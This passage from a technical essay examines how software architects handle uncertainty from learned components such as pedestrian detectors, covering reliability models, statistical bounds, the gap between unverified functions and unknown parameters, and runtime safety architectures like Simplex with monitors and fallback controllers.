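Bensalem and colleagues do not expect a strong enough guarantee for a network alone, so they would seek one for the network combined with a monitor that can reject its answers. Engineers would record the network's internal values on many inputs, group similar records and draw a box around each group. In use, the monitor would accept an answer if the internal values fell in a box where past answers were right, and reject it if they fell in a box where past answers were wrong. The engineers would also estimate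 how often the answers in each box are wrong and how often new inputs produce internal values that fall inside the boxes.

If a box contains 3,000 recorded cases and the network got all of them right, the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its error rate there. This assumes that the labels are correct, that the cases are independent, that future inputs come from the same distribution, and that the engineers drew the box before collecting the cases they count. With 1,000 boxes and a 5% risk that each limit is wrong, as many as 50 wrong limits could be expected. To keep the risk of even one wrong limit at 5%, engineers would need about 9,900 cases per box, all of which the network got right. Bensalem and colleagues leave the method for combining the estimates to future work, so their plan does not yet provide a guarantee.

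More recent work also favours probabilities. *Science of Safe AI* considers probabilistic and statistical verification more natural for learned components, since the models themselves are uncertain, but notes that it can give only probabilistic guarantees. The National Academies want components to report calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty. A component that claims to be 99% sure where a pedestrian will go should be right in 99% of such cases. Engineers need relatively little data to calibrate a component, but that data must closely match the data the component will receive in use. Calibration also holds only on average, so a component could be right in 99% of these cases overall but much less often for people in wheelchairs.

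The National Academies suggest dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting a separate accuracy target for each, so that good results in common situations do not hide bad ones in rare situations. This makes the evidence much more informative, but the 3/n bound then applies to each scenario separately. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 1,000 scenarios would take at least 3 million labelled tests with no errors. Many dangerous scenarios are so rare that engineers would have to stage or simulate them, and would then need evidence that a detector behaves the same way in the simulator as on the road.

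## Parameter uncertainty in conventional software design

Software architects have long put estimated failure rates into models of larger systems, often before anyone builds the systems. Major design decisions are expensive to change later, so architects try to compare designs before building them. Serban and colleagues write that earlier work dealt mostly with uncertain parameters, by which they mean methods for comparing designs using rough estimates.

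A software architect needs to know how often each component fails, how often users request each service and how long each step takes. Meedeniya, Moser and colleagues write in *Evaluating probabilistic models with uncertain model parameters* (2012) that these figures usually come from tests, earlier operation, records of similar products or experts' guesses, and are rarely accurate. Some of the uncertainty is epistemic, caused for example by incomplete testing, and some is stochastic, caused for example by changes in temperature or a driver's sudden decisions. The paper's probabilistic models represent both kinds as uncertainty about parameter values.

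### Cheung's reliability model

*Software reliability* usually means the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment, as *Software Reliability Theory* explains. For a system that handles separate requests, architects can instead ask how likely one request is to succeed.

Littlewood's *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure* (1979) described a program as a set of modules that pass control to one another, where both the modules and the transfers can fail. Cheung's *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (1980) observed that people can get reliable service from software with known errors, as long as their requests do not use the defective parts. The reliability of a service therefore depends on how reliable the components are and how often requests use each one.

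Architects usually write Cheung's model as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The next state depends only on the current one. Each component has a state, and there are two end states, "correct" and "failure". Component i fails with probability 1 − Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is its reliability. Otherwise it either finishes the request or passes control to another component. If xᵢ is the probability that a request now at component i ends correctly, then

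xᵢ = Rᵢ × (probability of finishing after i + Σ pᵢⱼ·xⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that i passes control to j. This gives one linear equation per component, which a computer can solve even if control sometimes returns to an earlier component.

Suppose every request uses component 1 and then component 2, with reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. One request in five then also uses component 3. Working backwards, x₃ = R₃ and x₂ = 0.98 × (0.8 + 0.2 × R₃), so the reliability of the whole system is

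R = 0.99 × 0.98 × (0.8 + 0.2 × R₃).

If the architect knows only that R₃ lies between 0.90 and 0.99, the system's reliability lies between about 0.951 and 0.968. This range is much narrower than R₃'s because most requests don't use component 3. If R₃ is 0.90, raising the share of requests that use component 3 from a fifth to a half lowers the system's reliability from 0.951 to 0.922.

### Methods for working with uncertain numbers

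Architects have several ways to deal with such ranges:

| Method | What the architect supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | A model and a best estimate of each parameter | How much the answer changes when one parameter changes |
| Bayesian estimation | Earlier knowledge and test data | A probable range for each parameter and its effect on the system |
| Sampling and robust optimisation | A probability distribution for each uncertain parameter, and a set of possible designs | The spread of results for each design, and designs that do well even with unfavourable values |
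| Fuzzy ranges | Optimistic, expected and pessimistic values, or labels such as "low" | A ranking of designs |
| Information value | Distributions, possible designs and goals | A shortlist, and the benefit of learning more before choosing |

Sensitivity analysis shows which estimates most need to be accurate. If R₃ is about 0.95, an error of 0.01 in component 2's reliability changes the system's reliability by about 0.0098, while the same error for component 3 changes it by only 0.0019. The architect can also work backwards from a target. If the customer requires a system reliability of 0.96, R₃ must be at least about 0.947.

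Cheung derived sensitivities with calculus, but Meedeniya and colleagues note that some quantities in the formulas are hard to estimate. They also criticise later methods for assuming that every parameter follows a normal distribution, which can produce impossible values for very reliable components. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01 implies a 16% chance that the reliability is above 1.

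Doran, Tran and colleagues (2011), in *Architecture-Based Reliability Analysis with Uncertain Parameters*, use Bayesian estimation, which combines earlier knowledge with data. Suppose the team initially considers every value of R₃ equally likely, and component 3 then passes 97 of 100 tests. R₃ now has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.916 and 0.989, which puts the system's reliability between 0.954 and 0.968 if the other two reliabilities are exact. If the component passes 970 of 1,000 tests, the system's range narrows to between 0.962 and 0.966, which is entirely above the required 0.96, so the team can stop testing. Doran and colleagues use such intervals to judge when engineers have enough data and how much earlier knowledge improved the estimate.

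### Sampling: an anti-lock braking system

When many parameters are uncertain, formulas become unwieldy, and architects use repeated random sampling instead. Meedeniya and colleagues demonstrated this on a model of a car's anti-lock brakes, with nine software components running on six small computers connected by three data buses. They treated the processors' speeds as known, but the failure rates and some of the probabilities of passing from one component to another as uncertain. For one computer, they allowed four possible failure rates spanning a thousandfold range, from 0.00004 to 0.04 per hour.

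Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random value for each uncertain parameter from its distribution.
2. Calculate the probabilities in the Markov chain from these values.
3. Solve the chain to get the system's reliability.
4. Repeat until the estimate settles down.

In 3,000 rounds, the reliability ranged from 0.85 to 0.999 and was not normally distributed. To get a cautious figure, Meedeniya and colleagues estimated the reliability that the system exceeds in 80% of rounds. Their stopping rule ended the sampling after 156 rounds with an estimate of about 0.9745. They used the same procedure to estimate response time and energy use.

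The procedure is reasonable, but the reliability figures look wrong. The listed failure rates are at most 0.08 per hour, and no component needs more than about 0.6 seconds of computing, so fewer than one request in 10,000 should fail. A reliability as low as 0.85 suggests that the calculation multiplied rates per hour by times in seconds without converting the units.

Architects can also use sampling to choose between designs. Suppose design A has an average reliability of 0.970 and exceeds 0.940 in 80% of rounds, while design B averages 0.965 and exceeds 0.955 in 80% of rounds. An architect who wants a robust design, one that does well even if the estimates turn out to be wrong, would choose B. Meedeniya, Aleti and Grunske (2012), in *Architecture-driven reliability optimization with uncertain model parameters*, applied this kind of optimisation to software reliability. The framework in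 *Robust archeopterix* automates the search for robust designs of systems built into other products, such as cars.

### Fuzzy ranges and the value of information

Early in a project, an architect may not know enough to supply a probability distribution. *GuideArch* (Esfahani, Malek and Razavi, 2013) lets the architect give optimistic, expected and pessimistic values instead, such as 8, 10 and 14 microjoules of battery use. It treats the expected value as fully possible, with possibility falling linearly to zero at the other two. To combine the effects of several choices on a property such as battery use, it adds the optimistic, expected and pessimistic values separately. A design ranks well if its expected score is good, its possible gains are large and its possible losses are small.

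The team tried the method on a real project, an Android system that lets emergency crews share maps, reports and video. Ten decisions, such as how to find a crew's location and which database to use, gave 6,912 possible designs. The client wanted each device to cost less than $750. That limit ruled out 5,040 designs once the team allowed for pessimistic costs. The client and the team then agreed to raise the limit to $1,000, which still ruled out 4,032.

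A method that used only the expected values would have chosen the design that GuideArch ranked 486th, which had the best expected score but a large possible loss. Taking uncertainty into account can therefore change the decision. The result is weaker evidence that the new decision was better, because the ranking came from GuideArch itself. Busari (2019), in *Modelling and Analysing Software Requirements and Architecture Decisions under Uncertainty*, objects that nobody can check fuzzy values against data.

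In *Uncertainty, Risk, and Information Value in Software Requirements and Architecture*, Letier, Stefan and Barr (2014) used probabilities for the same emergency system and also calculated what further information would be worth. In the three-component example, suppose R₃ is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.99, and the team could replace component 3 with one whose reliability is known to be 0.94. Component 3's expected reliability is 0.945, so the team would keep it. If a test could first reveal the true value of R₃, the team would switch whenever it was 0.90, and the expected reliability would rise to 0.965. The system would then complete about 4 more requests in every 1,000, which is the most such a test could be worth. If the replacement's reliability were only 0.89, the test would be worth nothing, because the team would keep component 3 whatever the result.

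Busari repeated the analysis of the emergency system with a new tool and shortlisted 15 designs. The design with the highest expected benefit scored 16.38 but had an estimated 99.97% risk of project failure, while the safest scored 15.17 with a risk of 3.9%. Knowing every parameter exactly before choosing would have raised the expected benefit by only 0.04, and no single parameter was worth investigating. Letier and colleagues' method put the gain at 0.05. These gains don't include any reduction in risk, so a manager worried about failure might still have good reason to investigate the parameters.

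The GuideArch team benefited from investigating further. Their analysis had identified location finding as the most critical decision, and when they looked into it they found an improved form of radio triangulation that they had not considered. Adding this option improved the best design and reduced its uncertainty. An information-value calculation cannot anticipate such a discovery because it compares only the designs already identified.

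### What the methods take for granted

To use any of these methods, an architect must know what each uncertain number refers to. R₃ is the share of requests that component 3 handles correctly, so it is meaningful only if someone has decided what the component should do. To estimate R₃, testers must also be able to tell success from failure. *Software Reliability Theory* describes a failure as the point at which a user perceives that the program no longer delivers the expected service, and in Cheung's model every request ends as either "correct" or "failure". For a component that adds up an invoice, testers can work out the right total and compare it with the component's output.

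None of this requires a proof that the component works, or even knowledge of how it works inside. Meedeniya and colleagues treat the braking components as black boxes, using only properties that engineers can observe from outside. Architects of conventional software have therefore often worked with components that nobody had formally verified.

They also have to assume that the model has the right structure, because these methods vary the model's numbers, not its equations. Suppose component 3 sometimes leaves corrupted data behind, which then causes 5% of the requests that never use component 3 to fail. With R₃ at 0.90, the system's true reliability would be about 0.912, well below the supposed minimum of 0.951. The architect could not have found this problem by trying other values of R₃ within its stated range, because the model has no path by which component 3 can affect those requests.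 More sampling would not reveal the apparent unit error in the braking example either, since every round uses the same formula.

Esfahani and colleagues state openly that their method does not address whether a team has found all the relevant properties, decisions and options.

### Uncertainty beyond parameters

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde discuss these wider doubts about conventional software in *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*. They point out that engineers are unsure whether their requirements and their assumptions about the environment are adequate and complete enough. The Warsaw landing accident involved a faulty assumption about the environment.

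Engineers can now record such doubts in a standard form. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, has published a specification for describing uncertainty in system models, including missing information, imprecise measurements, and behaviour that is not fully determined. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) adds this specification to a widely used modelling language. In one of its examples, a cruise control system that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, the engineer can mark the radar as possibly blocked and the cameras as possibly too imprecise. The engineer can also mark a step in the system's behaviour as uncertain, such as whether the signal needed for a decision will arrive, and note whether more information could reduce the doubt. None of this requires a numerical estimate. Seven case studies show that the notation can express many kinds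 of uncertainty, but Zhang and colleagues say they still need evidence that it helps engineers find further uncertainties or trace their effects.

Serban and colleagues are therefore right about the design-time methods they cite: robust optimisation, fuzzy comparison and sensitivity analysis. But engineers had recognised uncertainty about requirements, environments and models before ML components became common, and a classification that Serban and colleagues cite already includes automated learning as a source of uncertainty.

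## How an unverified function differs from an unknown parameter

Suppose an architect puts the pedestrian detector in place of component 3 in the earlier reliability example. The formula does not change:

R = 0.99 × 0.98 × (0.8 + 0.2 × R₃).

R₃ is now the share of images that the detector handles correctly, so the architect has to decide what "correctly" means. Imagine a test on 1,000 labelled images. In 900 of them, the detector draws a box for every labelled pedestrian. In 60 of the other 100, it misses only people more than 50 metres away. But in 100 of the 900, at least one box is so badly placed that the planner would misjudge where the person is. The same test then supports three values of R₃:

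| What counts as success | R₃ | System reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A box for every labelled pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.951 |
| A box for every labelled pedestrian within 50 metres | 0.96 | 0.962 |
| A well-placed box for every labelled pedestrian | 0.80 | 0.931 |

If the customer requires a system reliability of 0.96, the design passes under one definition and fails under the other two. The results also differ more than they did when R₃ had a clear meaning and the architect knew only that it lay between 0.90 and 0.99. Another million images would make each row more precise, but the architect still wouldn't know which row to use. All the rows also leave out any people the labellers overlooked.

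R₃ also depends on the operating conditions. Cheung's model includes how often requests reach each component, but not which images reach the detector. The architect could split component 3 into a day detector and a night detector, each with its own reliability, but this works only for differences that somebody has thought of. If engineers do not suspect that a classifier relies on snow in the background, they have no obvious reason to test it separately with and without snow.

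Once the architect has chosen a definition of success and a mix of images, R₃ is an ordinary parameter. Uncertainty about the detector also includes doubt about those two choices.

### Four questions about the unknown

Comparing the detector with two conventional components shows where it differs:

| | Sensor rated to ±0.5 mm | Hand-written invoice program | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
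| Does the unknown quantity have a definition? | Yes, the measurement error | Yes, the share of wrong totals | Only once someone chooses what counts as success |
| Can engineers bound it before deployment? | Yes, from the datasheet | Yes, if the tests resemble real use | Only for conditions like those in the tests |
| Does more data reliably shrink the uncertainty? | Yes | Usually | For a chosen definition and fixed conditions |
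| Does the design model stay valid meanwhile? | Yes | Usually | Often not, because failures can share a cause |

The sensor example comes from Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*. They classify its error as epistemic because engineers do not know the component's exact behaviour, and as low-risk because the manufacturer states the limits in advance.

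People who certify product security also have trouble defining the unknown quantity for ML components. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, a claim is often a list, such as permitted key sizes, which evaluators check one entry at a time. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, points out that a learned function is not a list, and that people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them beforehand. The study does not settle what a security requirement for a classifier should assert.

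Experts may also disagree about the right answer for a single image. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* gives the example of the boundary between diseased and healthy tissue, and suggests representing the disagreement as stochastic uncertainty in the output. This gives engineers a distribution to work with. But if half of the doctors draw the boundary in one place and half in another, a surgeon can't determine where to cut by measuring that split more precisely.

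In *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, Kläs (2018) calls the set of cases a model is meant for its application scope. One example is all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. If engineers have representative test images, they can bound the error rate within that scope before deployment, at a stated level of confidence. The guarantee no longer holds if someone drives the car in the United States.

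Suppose the error rate is at most e within the scope, and a share q of the inputs falls outside it. Every answer outside the scope might be wrong, so the overall error rate could be as high as

(1 − q)·e + q.

If e is 0.001 and q is 0.01, this limit is about 0.011, eleven times the error rate the tests support. Cutting the model's error rate within its scope tenfold lowers the limit only to about 0.010. Tests within the scope give no information about q. Kläs suggests monitoring known boundaries of the scope and using methods that recognise unfamiliar inputs. A car can easily check whether it is in Germany, but checking whether the object ahead is a valid traffic sign would require solving the problem the sign detector was supposed to solve.

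The invoice program's tests are also valid only for the conditions they represent, but its programmers can often make it reject anything else, such as an unknown currency.

More data helps in different ways depending on how engineers use it. More test images narrow the estimate of a defined error rate, just as more tests did for the conventional component 3. More training images change the detector itself. Kläs divides a model's error into three parts:

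- Variance is the part that comes from having trained on one particular sample of data. More data reduces it.
- Bias is the part that comes from a model too simple to capture the right rule. A more complex model reduces bias but tends to increase variance.
- Irreducible error remains whichever model the engineers choose.

The correct answers can change as well. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, and a network could not have learned the new ones from any number of photographs taken in 2016. Kläs considers such changes, known as concept drift, unavoidable in the long run for most learned models. A change in tax rates also makes an invoice program wrong, but a programmer can usually look up the new rate and correct the relevant line. Engineers have to collect new examples for the detector, retrain it and test it again.

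The last question is whether the architect's model of the system still works while the value is unknown. The reliability formula multiplies the components' reliabilities and has no term for failures with a common cause. All three components of the car's perception system use the same camera. Suppose detection and depth estimation each miss an obstacle in 1% of images, and the planner brakes if either of them notices it. If the failures are independent, both miss the obstacle in 1 image in 10,000. If every miss happens because low sun blinds both at once, they both miss it in 1 image in 100. An architect who assumed independence and tried failure rates from 0.5% to 2% would get answers between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 2,500, all far below 1 in 100.

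Conventional components can affect one another in unexpected ways too. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) describes software that measures silicon wafers in a chip factory. Other teams came to depend on data that the software's developers meant only for internal use. If a team had compensated for a bug in that data, fixing the bug made the team's own results wrong.

### Systems built around language models

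Systems with generative components contain both unknown parameters and unverified functions. In *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems*, Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues (2026) discuss a service that runs a language model for many users. Requests vary in length, and so do the answers, even for similar requests. Together, these variations cause longer delays than either would alone. Answer length is still a parameter, because it is clearly defined and engineers can measure, cap and predict it.

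False statements are harder to model. In another example from Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, one AI agent produces a false intermediate result and stores it in shared memory. A second agent retrieves it and uses it to choose the settings for a tool. Examining either agent alone would not reveal this chain. The paper proposes classifying combinations of uncertainties by whether one dominates, amplifies, conflicts with or is independent of another. It also warns that two countermeasures together can cause problems that neither causes alone. This is a position paper that works through three cases without measurements, so it gives architects a vocabulary for describing these systems but no evidence yet that the vocabulary improves designs.

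Even a number that represents uncertainty can change its meaning as it passes through a system. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor may have an exception to buy a laptop. The system finds passages about employees but very little about contractors. The language model drafts an answer and gives it a confidence score. Another program uses the score to decide what to do next, and the employee may see it as a warning. In a system like this, an auditor might later use a log of these scores to judge whether the assistant is fit to stay in service.

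The score originally measured confidence in one draft. Xia and colleagues stress that a score good enough for deciding which drafts to check first may not be good enough for authorising a system's use. An architect who uses a single variable for "the model's uncertainty" throughout the design would therefore be treating several different quantities as one, and varying that variable's value would not correct the error. Xia and colleagues list a formal theory of how such uncertainty signals combine as an open problem.

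### The detector in existing classifications

Researchers have classified uncertainty in many ways, often with conflicting terms. Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* and found nine definitions, under five names, just for where in a model the uncertainty lies. One common scheme has three locations: the values of a model's inputs or parameters, its structure, and its context, which is the part of the world it covers. Uncertainty about the detector can appear in all three. The value of R₃ is a parameter, the shared failures in low sun concern the model's structure, and a test that left out people in wheelchairs has the wrong context.

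According to *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), David Garlan named learning as a source of uncertainty in software as early as 2010. Serban and colleagues took the category "automated learning" from *A Classification Framework of Uncertainty in Architecture-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Mahdavi-Hezavehi, Avgeriou and Weyns. That framework concerns systems that change their own configuration as conditions change. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), explains that such systems typically learn about their surroundings and about which behaviours work best. Learning has a much larger role in the self-driving car, where it supplies the component's whole function.

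In a table based on the earlier classification, Weyns and colleagues locate the uncertainty from automatic learning in a model's structure or its inputs. They describe it as epistemic from the application's point of view, because the machine learns from limited data, and stochastic from the user's, because a statistical process produced the results. Serban and colleagues instead treat epistemic and stochastic uncertainty as separate sources that affect every ML component, whatever its application or context.

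The same table lists requirements elicitation and goal specification as further sources of uncertainty, separate from learning. The missing definition of a pedestrian falls under these two. Serban and colleagues give the lack of a specification as a reason for using deep learning, but their method represents only epistemic and stochastic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the process that generated the training data, so it does not cover the possibility that the labels follow the wrong definition.

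*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), which uses heart ultrasound as its example, similarly distinguishes uncertainty in what people know from uncertainty in the world itself. It adds that the second kind can turn into the first over time. For instance, whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb may be a matter of chance beforehand. Afterwards the outcome is fixed, but the recording may be too poor to show what happened.

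Other schemes rank uncertainty by how much people know about their own ignorance. In one that Mäkelburg and colleagues describe, the lowest level is known uncertainty, such as a failure rate with a statistical range. Two levels higher, people do not realise that they lack some knowledge and have no method for finding the gap. The developers whose Covid detectors distinguished adults from children were probably at this level. They could not have given a range for the resulting error because they did not know there was anything to estimate.

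For a working engineer, the most useful scheme is probably the one by Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer, which Kläs summarises. It divides the uncertainty by what the engineer can do about it:

- Model fit is the error that remains on good-quality data from the intended scope. Engineers can measure it with an ordinary test.
- Data quality covers the additional error caused by poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images. Engineers can estimate it if they have enough such images, which are often scarce.
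- Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is being used on the kind of case it was meant for.

Model fit is very close to parameter uncertainty, and scope compliance is the furthest from it. But engineers measure model fit against labels, so even this scheme has no separate category for doubt about whether the labels reflect what people want.

### Restating the doubt as a failure probability

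A sceptic could reply that all of this is still parameter uncertainty, because people can attach a probability to any doubt, including the doubt that they have chosen the wrong definition of success, and then put that number into a model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, note that people long treated uncertainty as almost the same thing as probability. Similarly, in MUDD, Serban and colleagues reduce each source of uncertainty to a probability of being "high" or "low", then vary some of these probabilities from 0 to 1, as an engineer would vary R₃.

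The sceptic is right that a probability can help with the decision. Suppose the architect counts only pedestrians within 50 metres, which gives an R₃ of 0.96, but thinks there is a 10% chance that this definition is inadequate and that the proper one would give 0.80. The expected value of R₃ is then

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.944.

That is just below the roughly 0.947 the system needs, so the doubt about the definition could alone lead the architect to reject the design.

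However, running more images through the detector makes the 0.96 more precise without changing the 10%, because the engineers judge every result by the definition they are unsure about. They could learn more about that definition by investigating near misses, or by asking experienced drivers when they start to slow down for someone far away. If they then replaced the definition, they would have to measure R₃ again.

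It is also hard to tell whether 10% was a good estimate. Kläs points out that nobody can judge a single uncertainty estimate, only how well many estimates match the observed errors. Engineers can do this for a detector's confidence scores on thousands of images, but a team chooses its definition of success only once or a few times per project, which is too few to check its estimates this way.

Assigning a probability to each doubt also doesn't show how the doubts combine. *AI for software engineering* (2025) warns that if each of 1,000 modules has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 37%. This assumes that faults in the modules are independent. If the only possible fault is a misunderstanding shared by every module, the chance that all are correct is 99.9%. If exactly one module is always faulty, and each is equally likely to be the one, each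 module still has a 99.9% chance of being correct, but the chance that all are correct is zero. The architect therefore needs to know how the faults are related, because the figure for each module is compatible with any chance from zero to 99.9% that all are correct.

### Unknown faults in hand-written software

Software engineers may object that they have never had complete specifications either. Shaw, who has worked on software architecture for decades, makes this case well. Much of what people need goes unsaid because it is a matter of expertise, habit or culture, so engineers usually make software good enough for its purpose instead of proving it correct.

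Shaw's example of the CrowdStrike failure in July 2024 also makes conventional software look more like machine learning. The security company released a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated its code in February and had now released only data. A network's weights are also data, and replacing them can change what a system does even if the code stays the same.

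Architects also commit to conventional components that they do not fully understand. Weyns and colleagues note that companies increasingly assemble systems from parts with different owners, who may change those parts without telling anyone.

Shaw writes that the statistical basis of large language models is "of a different kind" from the randomness that engineers already know, such as variation in physical devices or input data. That seems right if it refers to how the function came about, since other people can examine a programmer's reasons for a rule. But a detector with fixed weights gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, apart from small rounding effects, so randomness in the output is not what distinguishes ML components.

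The objection is mostly right. An unverified function differs from an unknown parameter in degree, but the degree affects which methods an architect can use. For an invoice program, the definition of a correct total is so nearly complete that treating the program's failure rate as a parameter does little harm. Treating a detector's failure rate as a parameter leaves out much of what the architect needs to worry about. Weyns and colleagues found that engineers increasingly knew how to handle uncertain parameters, but that handling parts of a system or environment that nobody fully knows in advance was still largely an open problem.

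### Learned components with full specifications

Some ML components do not have this uncertainty. For the small network that returns roughly the larger of two numbers, an engineer can calculate that the worst error for inputs between 0 and 100 is about 7.9, which violates the specification. Even so, nobody needs to be uncertain about what the network does. An engineer who has only tested a hand-written invoice program knows less about what that program does.

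This rules out the claim that learning by itself creates a new type of uncertainty. It helps less with the components that most concern designers because, as Alberti and colleagues note, the properties that researchers usually verify are narrow.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) makes a related point about proofs that a computer trained or ran a model in the stated way. Researchers have made progress on methods for producing such proofs, and in principle a company might use them to prove that it trained a detector only on legally obtained images. But these proofs can cover only characteristics that people can specify. The company could prove exactly how it produced the detector and still have no proof that the detector finds pedestrians.

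### What more training data can remove

Serban and colleagues call the impossibility of full verification "fundamental", yet they also write that more training data can remove epistemic uncertainty. It is odd that more data could remove much of the new uncertainty if it stems from a fundamental impossibility.

This matters for the design they recommend. They compare a perception system whose three components share one base network with a system that keeps them separate. When they raise all the epistemic uncertainties together with the stochastic uncertainty in depth estimation, the shared design does better at high values. They call it "realistic" to assume that their street images do not represent all driving scenarios, so epistemic uncertainty may be high. A few lines later, they call low epistemic uncertainty "more realistic" because more training data can remove it, and they note that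 the separate design does better in that case. An architect's choice of system could therefore depend on which assumption the architect accepts.

The two claims are logically compatible. A detector trained on an enormous collection of images might detect every pedestrian it encounters, even if nobody could prove that it would. But if data could justify a designer's confidence in the detector, the lack of a proof would cause little uncertainty, so it could not be the source of uncertainty that Serban and colleagues say it is.

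Serban later concedes that nobody can collect enough data for tasks as complex as object recognition, which makes the position more consistent. The epistemic part of the uncertainty would then be partially reducible on the scale that Mäkelburg and colleagues adopt, which runs from fully reducible to irreducible. They also add a category for cases where nobody knows whether an uncertainty can be reduced, and uncertainty about scenarios no one has thought of may belong there. More data of the same kind would still not settle what counts as success, because the people labeling the new images would apply the old definition.

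The distinction between an unverified function and an unknown parameter holds if it depends on whether the task can be fully specified, not on whether the component is learned. When people cannot fully specify what a component should do, its failure rate under a chosen definition is still an ordinary parameter, which architects can estimate with their existing methods. A different kind of doubt is whether that definition is adequate and whether the tests covered the conditions that matter. This doubt applies just as much to a hand-written pedestrian detector, but hardly at all to a trained network with a complete specification. Architects can assign it a probability when they have to choose between designs, but what they learn later may change the definition of success and therefore the meaning of R₃.

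## Designing a system around an unverified component

A car's architect may decide to use a pedestrian detector without being able to prove that it works or being sure what its failure rate leaves out. The rest of the car must then limit the harm from the detector's mistakes, which is harder the more the car's safety depends on the detector.

### Three ways to divide responsibility for safety

In the 2019 paper on inherent uncertainty, Serban set out three options. The first is to give all responsibility for safety to other components. A learned planner may then output any manoeuvre, including a dangerous one, and a separate program with its own sensors decides whether to carry it out, delay it or take another path. Engineers need only simple checks on the planner, such as whether it is still running. However, the program that carries out the plans becomes more complicated, and engineers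 have to get it right.

The second option gives the ML component part of the responsibility. The system uses an output only if it passes some test, or waits until the component's reported confidence is high enough. In Serban's example, a drone at high altitude should not meet any birds, so if its vision system detects one, the system can reject the detection based on the altimeter reading alone. Such rules need care because their assumptions can be wrong. In 1973 an airliner struck a vulture about 11 km above Ivory Coast.

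Under the third option, designers accept only a component whose safety properties they can verify, even if it is less capable. Serban imagines a planner for a spacecraft so far from Earth that messages take very long to arrive. The vancomycin controller would qualify, at least for its concentration limit, but a pedestrian detector would not, because nobody can write down the property that a verifier would have to prove.

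That leaves the first two options for the detector, and Serban's paper offers no finished design for either. Architects had made little progress on their own. Serban and Visser (2021), in *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, surveyed 48 software architects and found that concerns such as privacy influenced their decisions much less than traditional ones such as scalability. According to Serban's thesis, the architects also did not consider robustness important, and fewer than 5% managed the uncertainty with systems that adapt during operation.

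### Envelopes, monitors and fallback controllers

The Simplex architecture, a design for the first option, dates from the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the architecture was originally meant to let engineers safely test new, complex controllers on critical systems. A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system. A simple, safe controller can take over in dangerous situations, and a runtime monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

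The monitor's decision depends on a safety envelope, the set of situations from which the safe controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a car's monitor needs half a second to react, and the brakes reduce the car's speed by 6 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres before it starts to brake and 16 metres while braking, so it needs 23 metres to stop. The learned planner can drive as long as the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. Just before the distance shrinks to 23 metres, the monitor hands control to a program that brakes.

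This argument doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it holds for any planner, much as the seL4 proof covers malicious programs. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the envelope, which they can describe in distances and speeds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends verified envelopes for this reason, as a practical complement to other methods where complete verification is infeasible.

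The main drawback is that the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary, because engineers can usually prove that the fallback works in only some of the situations where it really would. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for a path-following robot. Their system has several fallback controllers and calculates a suitable envelope for the current conditions while it runs. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and they tested it both in simulation and on physical hardware.

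### Synergistic Simplex: a tested design

The car's monitor has to know where the nearest obstacle is. If it gets that information from the pedestrian detector, one missed pedestrian will mislead the planner and the monitor alike. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a separate safety layer with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric program that has no learned parts. Their earlier analysis guarantees that this program detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

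y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program.

Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is then guaranteed to detect a 50 cm obstacle from 30 metres away, and with the brakes described above, the car can stop in that distance from about 58 km/h. The program is guaranteed to detect a 30 cm obstacle only within 10 metres, which lowers the safe speed to about 30 km/h.

The guarantee is possible because the safety layer has an easier task than the detector. It only has to establish that something is there, not that it is a pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues use a height and a distance in place of a category that nobody can define. The drawback is that the safety layer cannot distinguish a child from a litter bin.

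In the team's previous design, Perception Simplex, the safety layer could only stop the car. Synergistic Simplex also lets the safety layer send obstacle locations to the planner, which may then find a way around them before the brakes engage. The safety layer can also use the learned lane detector to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignore the rest.

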